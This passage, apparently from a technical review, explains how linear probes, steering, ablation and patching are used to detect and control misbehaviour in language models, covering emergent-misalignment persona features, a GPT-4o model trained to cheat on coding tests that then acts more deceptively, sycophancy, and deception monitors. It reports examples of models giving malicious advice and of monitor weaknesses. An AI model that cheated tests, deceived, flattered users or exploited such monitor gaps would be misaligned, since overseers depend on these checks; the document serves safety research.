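where Δμ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance matrix within each class. The numerator is the squared gap between the average scores of the two classes, and the denominator is the variance of the score within a class. A small increase in the weight of signal j widens the gap in proportion to Δμ_j and raises the variance in proportion to the jth entry of Σw. At the best weights, the ratio of these two effects must be the same for every signal, because otherwise shifting weight between signals would improve the result. Σw is therefore proportional to Δμ, so

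w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ.

In the example, Σ has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.25), and Δμ is (2, 0). Since the second entry of Δμ is zero, w₁ + 1.25w₂ must also be zero, so the weights are proportional to 5 and −4. The score is then

5x₁ − 4x₂ = 5y + n − 4m.

The class means are now 10 apart, and the variance is 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. This puts the means 4.47 standard deviations apart and raises the AUROC to about 0.999. Subtracting signal 2 in full would remove n completely but add all of m, giving a slightly lower AUROC of 0.998.

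Common tests would rate signal 2 as important. Setting its weight to zero lowers the AUROC to 0.92. Shuffling its values between runs lowers the AUROC to 0.85, which is worse than using signal 1 alone, because the score now includes noise from unrelated runs. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for these and other popular methods on a similar two-signal problem. Most of the methods gave some importance to the signal that was unrelated to the class. The tests correctly show that the classifier uses signal 2. But they change only the classifier's inputs or weights, so they can't show what the monitored model would do if someone changed the signal inside it.

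### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues distinguish two vectors that people often confuse. A filter contains the weights that extract a score from the signals. A pattern shows how strongly each signal reflects that score. For a single score, their rule for turning a filter w into a pattern a is

a ∝ Σ_x w,

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the signals over all runs, with both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one signal and the score. In the example, Σ_x has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.25), because the difference between the classes adds 1 to the variance of signal 1. The filter (5, −4) therefore gives the pattern (10 − 4, 5 − 5) = (6, 0), which correctly shows that only signal 1 reflects the class.

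The size of a filter weight does not indicate the size of the corresponding pattern entry. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a channel with no information about the class gets twice the weight of the informative one. The filter and pattern point the same way when the signals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but activations rarely meet these conditions.

A pattern is also not evidence of causation. The feature for prompt length would have a non-zero entry because its average differs between runs with and without cheating, and so would a signal that the cheating produced. For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is always proportional to the difference of means, so it identifies the noise-cancelling signals but can't separate causes from other signals whose means differ between the classes.

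### The best probe and the best steering direction

Steering a model means adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did with SAE features. Suppose that, in the two-signal example, the behaviour depended only on signal 1. Adding a vector of length 1 along the difference of means would raise signal 1 by 1. Adding a vector of the same length along the best filter would raise it by only 5/√41, or about 0.78, because part of that vector would change signal 2.

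Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the same thing happens in language models. They used the directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, Σ matters less and the direction approaches the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the direction approaches the Fisher discriminant, provided there are enough examples to invert Σ. They had fewer examples than coordinates, so they could only approximate that end. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate within a class. In the two-signal example, the weights are (1, −0.8) when λ is zero, (1, −0.42) when it is τ, and (1, −0.08) when it is 10τ.

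A direction can appear to steer well only because it disrupts the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared the directions' effects on the target behaviour at the same average level of disruption. They measured disruption as the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the intervention, on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. For truthfulness, they measured the effect as the change in the model's preference for a true answer over the most likely false one. For sentiment, they used the change in the log-odds of positive words.

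The table gives the range of λ, in units of τ, that worked best for each purpose. The last two columns compare the steering effect at λ = τ, which is close to the best probe in most cases, with that of the difference of means. The probe and the steering intervention used somewhat different texts in the main experiment and matching texts in a second experiment.

| Concept | Model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Relative effect at λ = τ | Relative effect, matched texts |
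|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 1–3 | 316 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 100–316 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.3–1 | 32 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 32 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 32 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 10–32 | 100% | 54% |

In every row, the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means than the best probes were. The researchers repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and the same was true in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 55 of those 59, the group of best steering directions did not overlap with the group of best probes, and in the other four they partly overlapped. Layers of the same model are not independent tests, but the consistency across three model families makes the result fairly convincing for these two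 concepts.

Geometry explains much of the gap. The probe-end directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference of means. The researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along them for the same side effect, but this only partly made up for the poor alignment. In all six rows, a calculation correctly predicted which directions would steer best by assuming that only movement along the difference of means affects behaviour.

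In the main experiment on sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better than the difference of means. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 130% for Gemma on truthfulness arose mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt made the difference of means much less effective. The finding that probing and steering favour different directions is therefore more reliable than any rule for choosing the best steering direction.

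### When the difference of means also fails

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. But steering with the difference of means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. An SAE feature fired on 88% of invented names and no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model refused.

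The difference of means may have failed because the labels recorded whether the place existed, not whether the model refused to answer. The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented places, so pushing its activations towards those for such questions need not produce a refusal. Comparing refusals with fabrications, all in response to invented places, would give a better steering direction.

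Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the model's output weights for words such as "cannot". It had a cosine similarity of −0.06 with the difference of means and 0.12 with a detection direction built from other output words. Unrelated directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between such directions doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They could reliably stop the model from putting code fences around its JSON output, even though the difference of means for that behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked.

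Combining different situations in one dataset can also produce a good probe that steers poorly. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions, such as a developer's system prompt asking for JSON and a user asking for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts. A covariance-adjusted direction similar to the Fisher discriminant, applied at the last token of the prompt, predicted which side the model would follow with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of up to 97%. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the instructions and which side had made which request reached 80%.

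The researchers then steered the model on four types of conflict. They excluded broken output because in one setting the model appeared to follow the system prompt 27.6% of the time, even though 98.3% of its answers were repetitive loops. The table shows how often the model followed the system prompt in the remaining answers.

| Steering direction at layer 12 | System prompt followed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
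| Covariance-adjusted direction, the best at separating outcomes | 15.6% |
| Average of four probes, one per type of conflict | 53.0% |

No single probe for one type of conflict worked nearly as well as the average. At a lower strength, the four probes gave 11–26% when used separately and 39.5% when averaged. A probe trained on all the conflicts can improve its accuracy by recognising their type, because the model follows the system prompt more often in some types than in others. A probe trained on only one type can't use this shortcut. Averaging the four probes may have strengthened what they shared and weakened what was specific to each type. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not steer with the plain difference of means, so we don't know from their experiment whether it would have worked better. The average also failed in two of the eight arrangements of the instructions, and the steering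 results cover only one model.

Other researchers have found similar gaps for different concepts. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a signal in Gemma for whether a prompt presents an earlier financial outcome as realised. The signal generalised to new prompts, but steering with it did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports at most partial control over empathy, even when the researchers added or removed the relevant directions at every layer. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) is closer to anomaly monitoring. The researchers detect tool misuse with a probe on a few neurons but don't assume that the probe's weights will steer the model. Instead, they take what a larger set of neurons adds to the residual stream and build steering directions from the average difference between correct and failed runs.

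### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a more general explanation of why steering fails. They measure a concept by the total probability the model gives to a set of tokens that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. A model first computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

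p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

A small push v on an activation changes the logits by about Δz = Jv, where the matrix J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each coordinate of the activation. Differentiating the softmax gives

Δp_i ≈ p_i(Δz_i − m), with m = Σ_j p_j Δz_j.

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average m. Let r_i be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the concept's total probability is

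Σ_i r_i p_i(Δz_i − m),

which is the covariance between r and Δz when each token counts in proportion to its probability. Any covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

change ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment. Capacity measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. It is zero if every logit rises by the same amount, because the probabilities then don't change. Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability, so it is small when the concept is very unlikely or almost certain. Alignment measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others, and it can be negative.

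Suppose "cannot" is the only token for refusal and has a probability of 0.2. A push raises its logit by 0.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged. Capacity is 0.04, responsiveness is 0.4 and alignment is 1, so the predicted increase in probability is their product, 0.016, and the exact increase is 0.0165. If "cannot" had started with a probability of one in 10,000, the same push would have added about 0.00001.

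To see how much each factor matters, the researchers steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters towards 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of ordinary text. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, making the concept less likely.

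Capacity is also limited to a small part of activation space. Shafran and Geva calculated how sensitive the output was to movement in each direction, then summarised the spread of these sensitivities as an effective number of dimensions:

(Σ_i s_i)² / Σ_i s_i²,

where the s_i are the eigenvalues of the sensitivity matrix. If the output were equally sensitive to 30 perpendicular directions and insensitive to all others, this number would be 30. The median was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or 0.7–1.2% of the available dimensions. A probe can use information in any of the remaining 99%, but pushing the activation along those dimensions has little effect on the output.

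The sensitive dimensions vary with the text, and so does the best direction for a given concept. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two different passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When a direction taken from one passage was used on another, it had at most 40% of the alignment of the second passage's own best direction. A fixed steering direction can therefore work well in one conversation and fail in another, even if the probe detects the concept in both.

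Shafran and Geva used these results to build what they call causal probes. For each concept and layer, they averaged the sensitivity matrices over many texts, kept the 128 most sensitive directions (about 3% of the total), and trained a linear probe that could use only those directions. Steering scores, which combined expression of the concept with fluency, improved by a median of 17% on Llama, 23% on Mistral, 57% on Qwen and 118% on Gemma. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

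These gains are relative to ordinary probes, but the difference of means often steered about as well as the causal probes. The causal probes also need a list of tokens that express the concept, which is reasonable for refusal or place names but less so for deception, since a lie and an honest answer can use the same words.

### What poor steering means for an alarm

A signal can help predict anomalous behaviour even if changing it has little effect on that behaviour, just as a barometer helps predict the weather without affecting it. When the signal warns of a problem, the operator can stop the run or send it to a person for review without changing the signal inside the model.

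In the two-signal example, the best combination catches 98% of anomalies at a 1% false-positive rate. An operator who dropped signal 2 because it has nothing to do with the behaviour would be left with signal 1, which catches 37% at the same false-positive rate. However, the combination depends on the two signals continuing to share their noise. If a change in the inputs or the model made their noise independent, the combination's AUROC would fall to 0.85, as it does when signal 2 is shuffled.

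Choosing a direction because it steers well can also make an alarm worse. In Sadeghi and Becker's main experiment, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. Shafran and Geva's causal probes lost about three percentage points of accuracy, which raised the error rate by more than half, from 6.2% to 9.6%. The ordinary probe is the better choice for someone who only needs an alarm.

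An operator can use one direction to detect a behaviour and another to change it. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on factual questions, to make models say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. A probe flagged the questions that the model was unlikely to answer correctly, and they steered only on those, using a difference-of-means direction. They compared this with steering on every question, at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. On wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, selective steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 29 percentage points in Llama, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for steering on every question. Flagging questions by the model's uncertainty about the first token of its answer, instead of with a probe, worked better in Llama and slightly worse in Qwen.

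## Testing a signal by intervening on it

Before trying to prevent a behaviour by changing a signal, an operator has to find out whether the signal causes the behaviour. Researchers test this with three interventions: steering, ablation and activation patching.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering tests whether a signal is sufficient for a behaviour. If raising a deception signal makes an honest model lie, the signal is sufficient to produce lying, at least in that context and at that strength.

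Ablation removes the signal. For a direction d of length one, the researcher replaces each activation h with

h − (h·d)d,

which sets the projection onto d to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. For example, the activation (3, 4, 7) has a projection of 5 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so ablation subtracts (3, 4, 0) and leaves (0, 0, 7). If a model that used to lie stops lying, the signal was necessary for the behaviour. Zero may be an unusual value for the signal, so a gentler version sets the projection to its average over normal runs.

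Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Suppose a model answers one prompt honestly and a similar prompt deceptively. The researcher saves the activation at a chosen layer and token in the honest run, repeats the deceptive run with the saved activation in the same place, and lets the later layers continue. If the answer becomes honest, the difference between the runs passes through that layer and token. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the deceptive activation is sufficient to make the honest run deceptive. To test one direction instead of the whole activation, the researcher copies only the projection:

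h + ((h′ − h)·d)d,

where h′ is the saved activation. Patching inserts only values that the model has produced itself, which steering does not guarantee.

Steering with a negative strength resembles ablation but is a different test. If the projection is 5 and the researcher subtracts 10, the result is −5, a value the model may never reach without intervention. The behaviour may then stop because the value is unusual rather than because the signal is missing.

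### Forced routes and backup routes

Suppose a toy model misbehaves whenever A + 0.1C is at least 1. Signal A is 1.5 in runs with misbehaviour and 0 in normal runs, while signal C varies between 0 and 2 in both. C never decides the outcome, because it adds at most 0.2 to the total. But if a researcher steers a normal run by adding 10 to C, the total reaches at least 1 and the model misbehaves. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that C causes misbehaviour in unsteered runs. Ablating C would reveal the mistake, because the total in a misbehaving run would still be 1.5. Patching would reveal it too, because copying C from a misbehaving run into a normal one brings the total to at most 0.2.

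Ablation can lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose the model also has a backup signal B, which stays at 0 while A is active but rises to 1.5 and takes over when A is ablated. Ablating A then leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the researcher may conclude that A is irrelevant although it caused every natural case. Near-duplicate features have the same effect even if neither rises, because removing one leaves the other in place. Recording which other signals rise after an ablation can reveal a backup, and ablating both signals together would confirm it.

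A signal can also be necessary for a behaviour without being specific to it. Ablating whatever lets a model write grammatical sentences would stop it from lying, but it would stop honest answers too.

### Controls

The simplest control repeats the intervention with random directions of equal size. This control is easy to pass. Shafran and Geva found that the output responds mainly to about 1% of the dimensions of activation space, and a random direction mostly misses them. Random features from the same SAE dictionary are a stricter control, and steering towards an unrelated concept, such as formal language, is stricter still. If steering towards the unrelated concept produces as many lies as steering with the deception signal, the lies may come from disrupting the model.

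Researchers should also compare signals at the same level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did using unrelated Wikipedia text. The emergent-misalignment studies below instead limit the share of incoherent answers to 10%. Incoherence is easier to measure, but this limit can miss damage that leaves the text fluent, such as lost knowledge.

As with probes, researchers need to test the chosen signals on prompts they did not use for selection. Testing them on other kinds of misbehaviour shows how general their effect is.

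### OpenAI's persona features

The best-known use of these tests concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples of one narrow kind makes it malicious in unrelated conversations. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of incorrect advice in one field at a time, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

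To find the cause, they trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer and narrowed the features down in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and average each feature's strength over the tokens.
2. Rank the features by how much their average rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
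3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. Try 15 strengths for each of the 40, use the highest that leaves at most 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten features with the strongest effect.

This takes about 1,600 steering tests, compared with 15,000 for trying every strength on all 1,000 candidates.

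The final ten features ranked 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd by size of increase. The nine features that increased most were not among them, so a researcher who assumed the largest increases were causes would have started with the wrong features.

The researchers named the tenth-ranked feature "toxic persona". In ordinary documents, it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. Its peak strength distinguished such prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm or satire.

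When the researchers raised the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, for example, it responded with a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Lowering the feature in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The filter ranked features by how much misalignment they induced in the original model, so lowering the feature in the fine-tuned models is a partly separate test, though it used the same 44 prompts.

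The feature is therefore sufficient to produce misalignment at the strengths tested. The evidence that misalignment depends on it is less direct, because the researchers lowered it by negative steering, which can push it below its natural range. Returning the feature to its level in the original GPT-4o would be a cleaner test. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Raising this feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, while raising a satire feature did produce factual errors.

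The rise in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in the experiments on synthetic advice and code. Even one of the 44 prompts was enough to classify the models accurately. But the researchers had used some of these models to rank the features, so models given new kinds of training would be a harder test. Some GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers as they became incoherent, and the feature was barely active in them. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon. If so, the feature detects one kind of misalignment and can miss others.

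The feature may also give an early warning of misalignment. It rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were incorrect, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who saw this warning would still have to decide whether to correct a model that behaves well on every test.

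A version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests also scored zero on the main test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model that did not cheat. The cheating model was more deceptive on other tests. For example, it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it did not have. Raising the toxic persona feature did not increase this behaviour, but raising a separate deception feature did. The toxic persona feature was therefore a sign that something was wrong with the model, but it did not cause all of the model's bad behaviour.

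The researchers also investigated why fine-tuning strengthens the feature. When they strengthened it in the original model, the loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice thus strengthens the feature because doing so lowers the loss, and the broader misbehaviour arises as a side effect.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They knew what misbehaviour to look for, it was common and simple to grade, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also ranked features using the fine-tuning examples instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features still reached the top 100, so someone reading the list might have noticed them. But the steering step requires a way to measure the behaviour, and there isn't one when nobody knows what to look for.

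### Blocking features during training

BLOCK-EM tests a similar set of features by preventing them from changing in the first place. After choosing 20 features of Llama-3.1-8B by steering in both directions, Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that misalignment strengthens, the penalty on each token is

max(0, z − z₀)²,

where z is the feature's strength in the model under training and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original. If the original strength is 2, a rise to 5 costs 9 and a fall to 1 costs nothing. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applies only to falls.

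The researchers trained the model to give bad financial advice and tested it on prompts they had not used to select the features. Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21% with almost no increase in incoherent answers. A penalty 100 times as large reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. When they also froze the layers after the constrained one, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its original level.

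Penalising the same 20 features also worked for other kinds of bad advice and for insecure code. Averaged over six domains, one setting of the penalty cut misalignment by 93% and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. The models still gave the bad advice they had been trained to give, only about 4% less in relative terms, so the penalty mainly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading. Penalising random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, had little or only partial effect. This supports using the steering tests to choose features.

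However, misalignment gradually returned over more epochs (passes through the training data), even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used patching to locate the new route. They ran the original model and the misaligned one on the same prompts. At each token of the answer, they replaced the misaligned model's activation at layer 20, the constrained layer, with the original model's. This eliminated the misaligned answers without increasing refusals or incoherence.

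The result shows that the later layers alone did not produce the misbehaviour. It doesn't identify a specific feature, because the patch replaced everything at that layer. Two other experiments narrow down the explanation. Misalignment still returned when the researchers froze all the later layers, and a new search found other features at layer 20 that could steer it. Blocking the old and new features together kept misalignment lower but did not eliminate it.

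During training, the model learned another way to produce the misaligned behaviour, because the training data still rewarded that behaviour and the penalty covered only 20 features. The original features did cause misalignment in the ordinary fine-tuned model, but they were not the only possible causes. In the toy model, by contrast, the backup signal takes over as soon as someone removes the main one.

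### Do the findings carry over to open models?

OpenAI's study used GPT-4o, whose activations outsiders cannot read. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their whole procedure on Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-7B with similar results. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for persona features in four open models. They compared each misaligned model with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that features that only track medicine or law would cancel out. They then read descriptions of the 200 features whose activation had risen most in each field, picked candidates, and steered the models with them.

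In the table, a feature counts as successful if it induced misalignment while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. This limit does not apply to the fine-tuning rates.

| Model | Features tested | Successful features | Highest misalignment from steering | Highest misalignment from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
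| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The main finding does carry over, since single features could induce misalignment in every model. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3, responds to attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or uncensored character, much like OpenAI's toxic persona feature. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature's activation rose did not predict how well it steered the model.

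Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model from the same lists of 200. The highest misalignment rates from these features averaged 0.06% in both Gemma 2 and Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, compared with 4.63%, 2.22% and 3.28% for the chosen features. This is a demanding control because the random features had also risen during fine-tuning. Reading the descriptions therefore helped to pick out effective features, though most of the chosen ones still had little effect.

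The 62% from steering Gemma 3 is an impressive steering result but harder to interpret as evidence about fine-tuning. It is well above the 35% that fine-tuning produced, so steering may have changed the feature more than fine-tuning does. Lowering features in misaligned models is more informative about what those models use, but the results were mixed. Lowering one Gemma 2 feature reduced misalignment to about 1% in all three fields, but lowering the features that induced the most misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not reliably remove it.

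Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened also often worked. In Gemma 2, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment after medical fine-tuning from 27.5% to 1.25%. This probably moved the model towards its usual assistant manner, which made malicious answers unlikely. A lack of politeness seems unlikely to have caused the misalignment, so an intervention can be a good remedy without identifying the original cause.

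### Retraining the neurons behind sycophancy

Researchers can also use a probe to decide which parts of a model to retrain. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) tried this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. They trained a linear probe on SAE features from several layers of Gemma 2, translated its weights back into the model's own coordinates, and selected the roughly 3% of coordinates with the most weight. They then fine-tuned the model on non-sycophantic answers while blocking updates to the rest of the model. They use "neurons" to mean coordinates of the vectors that enter and leave a layer's feed-forward block, rather than units inside it.

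The table shows how often Gemma-2-2B chose the sycophantic answer over a neutral one on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Language-technology research | 91.3% | 50.0% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% |

Sycophancy fell sharply on two sets and rose on the third, but the two improved scores are almost exactly what a model would get by choosing between the answers at random. The model may have stopped deferring to users, or it may have lost the ability to tell the answers apart. On a separate set of open-ended questions, it chose the sycophantic answer as often as before in the sycophantic cases, and its accuracy on neutral cases fell from 69% to 62%.

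Even a clear improvement would not show that the selected neurons had caused the sycophancy, because training can give neurons a role they did not have before. O'Brien and colleagues compared their method with other ways of reducing sycophancy and with neurons chosen by a probe on raw activations, but not with a random 3% of neurons trained on the same data. That control would show whether the selection mattered. Ablating the selected neurons before any retraining would test whether the original model's sycophancy depended on them.

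### A predictor of correctness that did not steer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about a logic question, before the model had stated an answer. It predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. Much of the probe's advantage may come from detecting which questions are hard. But on a second set of questions, the probe scored a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs.

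Kirin tried to make the model answer correctly more often by steering it, and chose the direction in seven ways:

- the weights of a probe;
- the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers;
- a rescaled version of the probe direction;
- the gradient of a probe's score, which gives the direction that raises the score fastest;
- three small trained networks, one derived from a classifier, one trained to favour the correct answer, and one trained by reinforcement learning.

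None of them consistently changed how often the model was right.

These tests were too small to rule out a useful effect. Most used between 6 and 12 tasks. The test of the network trained by reinforcement learning, for example, used 12 tasks with four answers each. Of the 48 answers in each condition, 23 (47.9%) were correct with the network, 22 (45.8%) with a random direction of the same size and 21 (43.8%) without steering. Reliably detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% would take nearly 400 independent answers in each condition.

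The pushes were also very small, and Kirin applied them only at the last prompt token, whereas OpenAI steered at every token. The directions came from earlier probes, not from the one with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin accepts that larger pushes or other methods might work.

There is also reason to expect steering to fail here even if the probe is accurate. A model can adopt a malicious tone in answer to almost any question, but it can solve a logic problem only by carrying out the right steps. A signal that reasoning is going well may result from those steps, in which case raising it would not supply any that are missing.

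### Requiring an ablation check

Researchers often accept a probe direction for interventions once it detects and steers a behaviour. A 2026 proposal would also require an ablation check each time the model changes. The operator would remove the direction at every token and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. If the behaviour did not clearly decline, the operator would not use that direction to control it.

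The reasoning is sound, because a difference of means can combine a cause with something that merely accompanies it. Suppose anomalous runs exceed normal ones by 1 along a causal coordinate and by 3 along a coordinate for formal language. The difference of means is (1, 3), or (0.32, 0.95) after scaling to length one. Ablating this direction from an informal anomalous run with the activation (1, 0) leaves (0.9, −0.3), so 90% of the cause remains. Steering with a large multiple of the scaled direction could still change the behaviour, because each unit adds 0.32 to the causal coordinate.

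The evidence for the proposal is thin because it covers only refusal and sycophancy in four model families. In one model, ablating a logistic-regression direction reduced refusal, but ablating the difference of means did not. In another model, the reverse happened for sycophancy. These results support testing each direction individually, but not preferring either method in general. The proposal also includes a rule for choosing between two versions of the difference of means, but the rule's cutoff comes from the same experiments that serve as evidence for it.

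The check would be most useful to operators who plan to suppress a behaviour by removing a signal, since it tests that action. It needs the controls described above, including a random direction and a measure of damage to ordinary answers. Operators should also repeat it on several kinds of prompt, because a backup route may exist in only some contexts. If the check fails, they have good reason to try another direction or remove several at once, but the original signal could still be a real cause, with a backup route compensating for its removal.

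## Whether causal signals are also the stable ones

Operators would have less to recheck after each change if the signals that cause a behaviour were also the ones that keep predicting it. There is good reason to expect this, because the relation between a cause and its effect depends only on the process that produces the effect, and should hold as long as that process stays intact. A non-causal correlation also depends on other conditions and can end when any of them changes, as with the barometer carried up a mountain.

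In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) reason that if causes give stable predictions, searching for stable predictions can help to find causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, requires data from several environments, but researchers don't have to intervene deliberately or specify how the environments differ.

### Invariant causal prediction

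Let Y measure the behaviour and X_j the signals. For a set S of signals, the method tests whether one rule holds in every environment e:

Y^e = μ + Σ_{j in S} γ_j X_j^e + ε^e.

The signals may have any distribution, but the constant μ, the weights γ_j and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same everywhere, and the noise must be independent of the signals in S. The faster of the two versions of the method has three steps:

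1. Record the signals and the behaviour in at least two environments.
2. For every set of signals, including the empty set, fit one regression to all the data and compare its errors between environments. Reject the set if their mean or variance differs significantly.
3. Return only the signals that appear in every set that passes.

For behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, a researcher can fit a logistic regression and compare the average errors.

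Suppose a judge scores each run for deception, and a monitor has three signals. Signal C measures a conflict between the model's instructions, which causes deception. Signal B is a by-product that responds to deceptive text the model has already written. Signal T marks financial topics. Let

Y = C + ε and B = Y + n,

where ε and n are independent noise with variance 1. In the first environment, C has variance 1, and conflicts arise mostly in conversations about money, so T = C + m, where m is also independent noise with variance 1. In the second, C has variance 4 and T has nothing to do with it. The table shows the best regression in each environment, given unlimited data.

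| Signals in the set | Weights, first environment | Weights, second environment | Error variance, first | Error variance, second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2 | 5 | Rejected |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| B | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 | Rejected |
| T | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 5 | Rejected |
| C, B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |
| C, T | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
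| B, T | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.83, 0 | 0.6 | 0.83 | Rejected |
| C, B, T | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

Four sets pass, and C is the only signal in all of them, so the method correctly returns C. But C and B together are just as stable across these environments as C alone and predict deception with half the error variance, so someone who only wanted to predict deception would use both.

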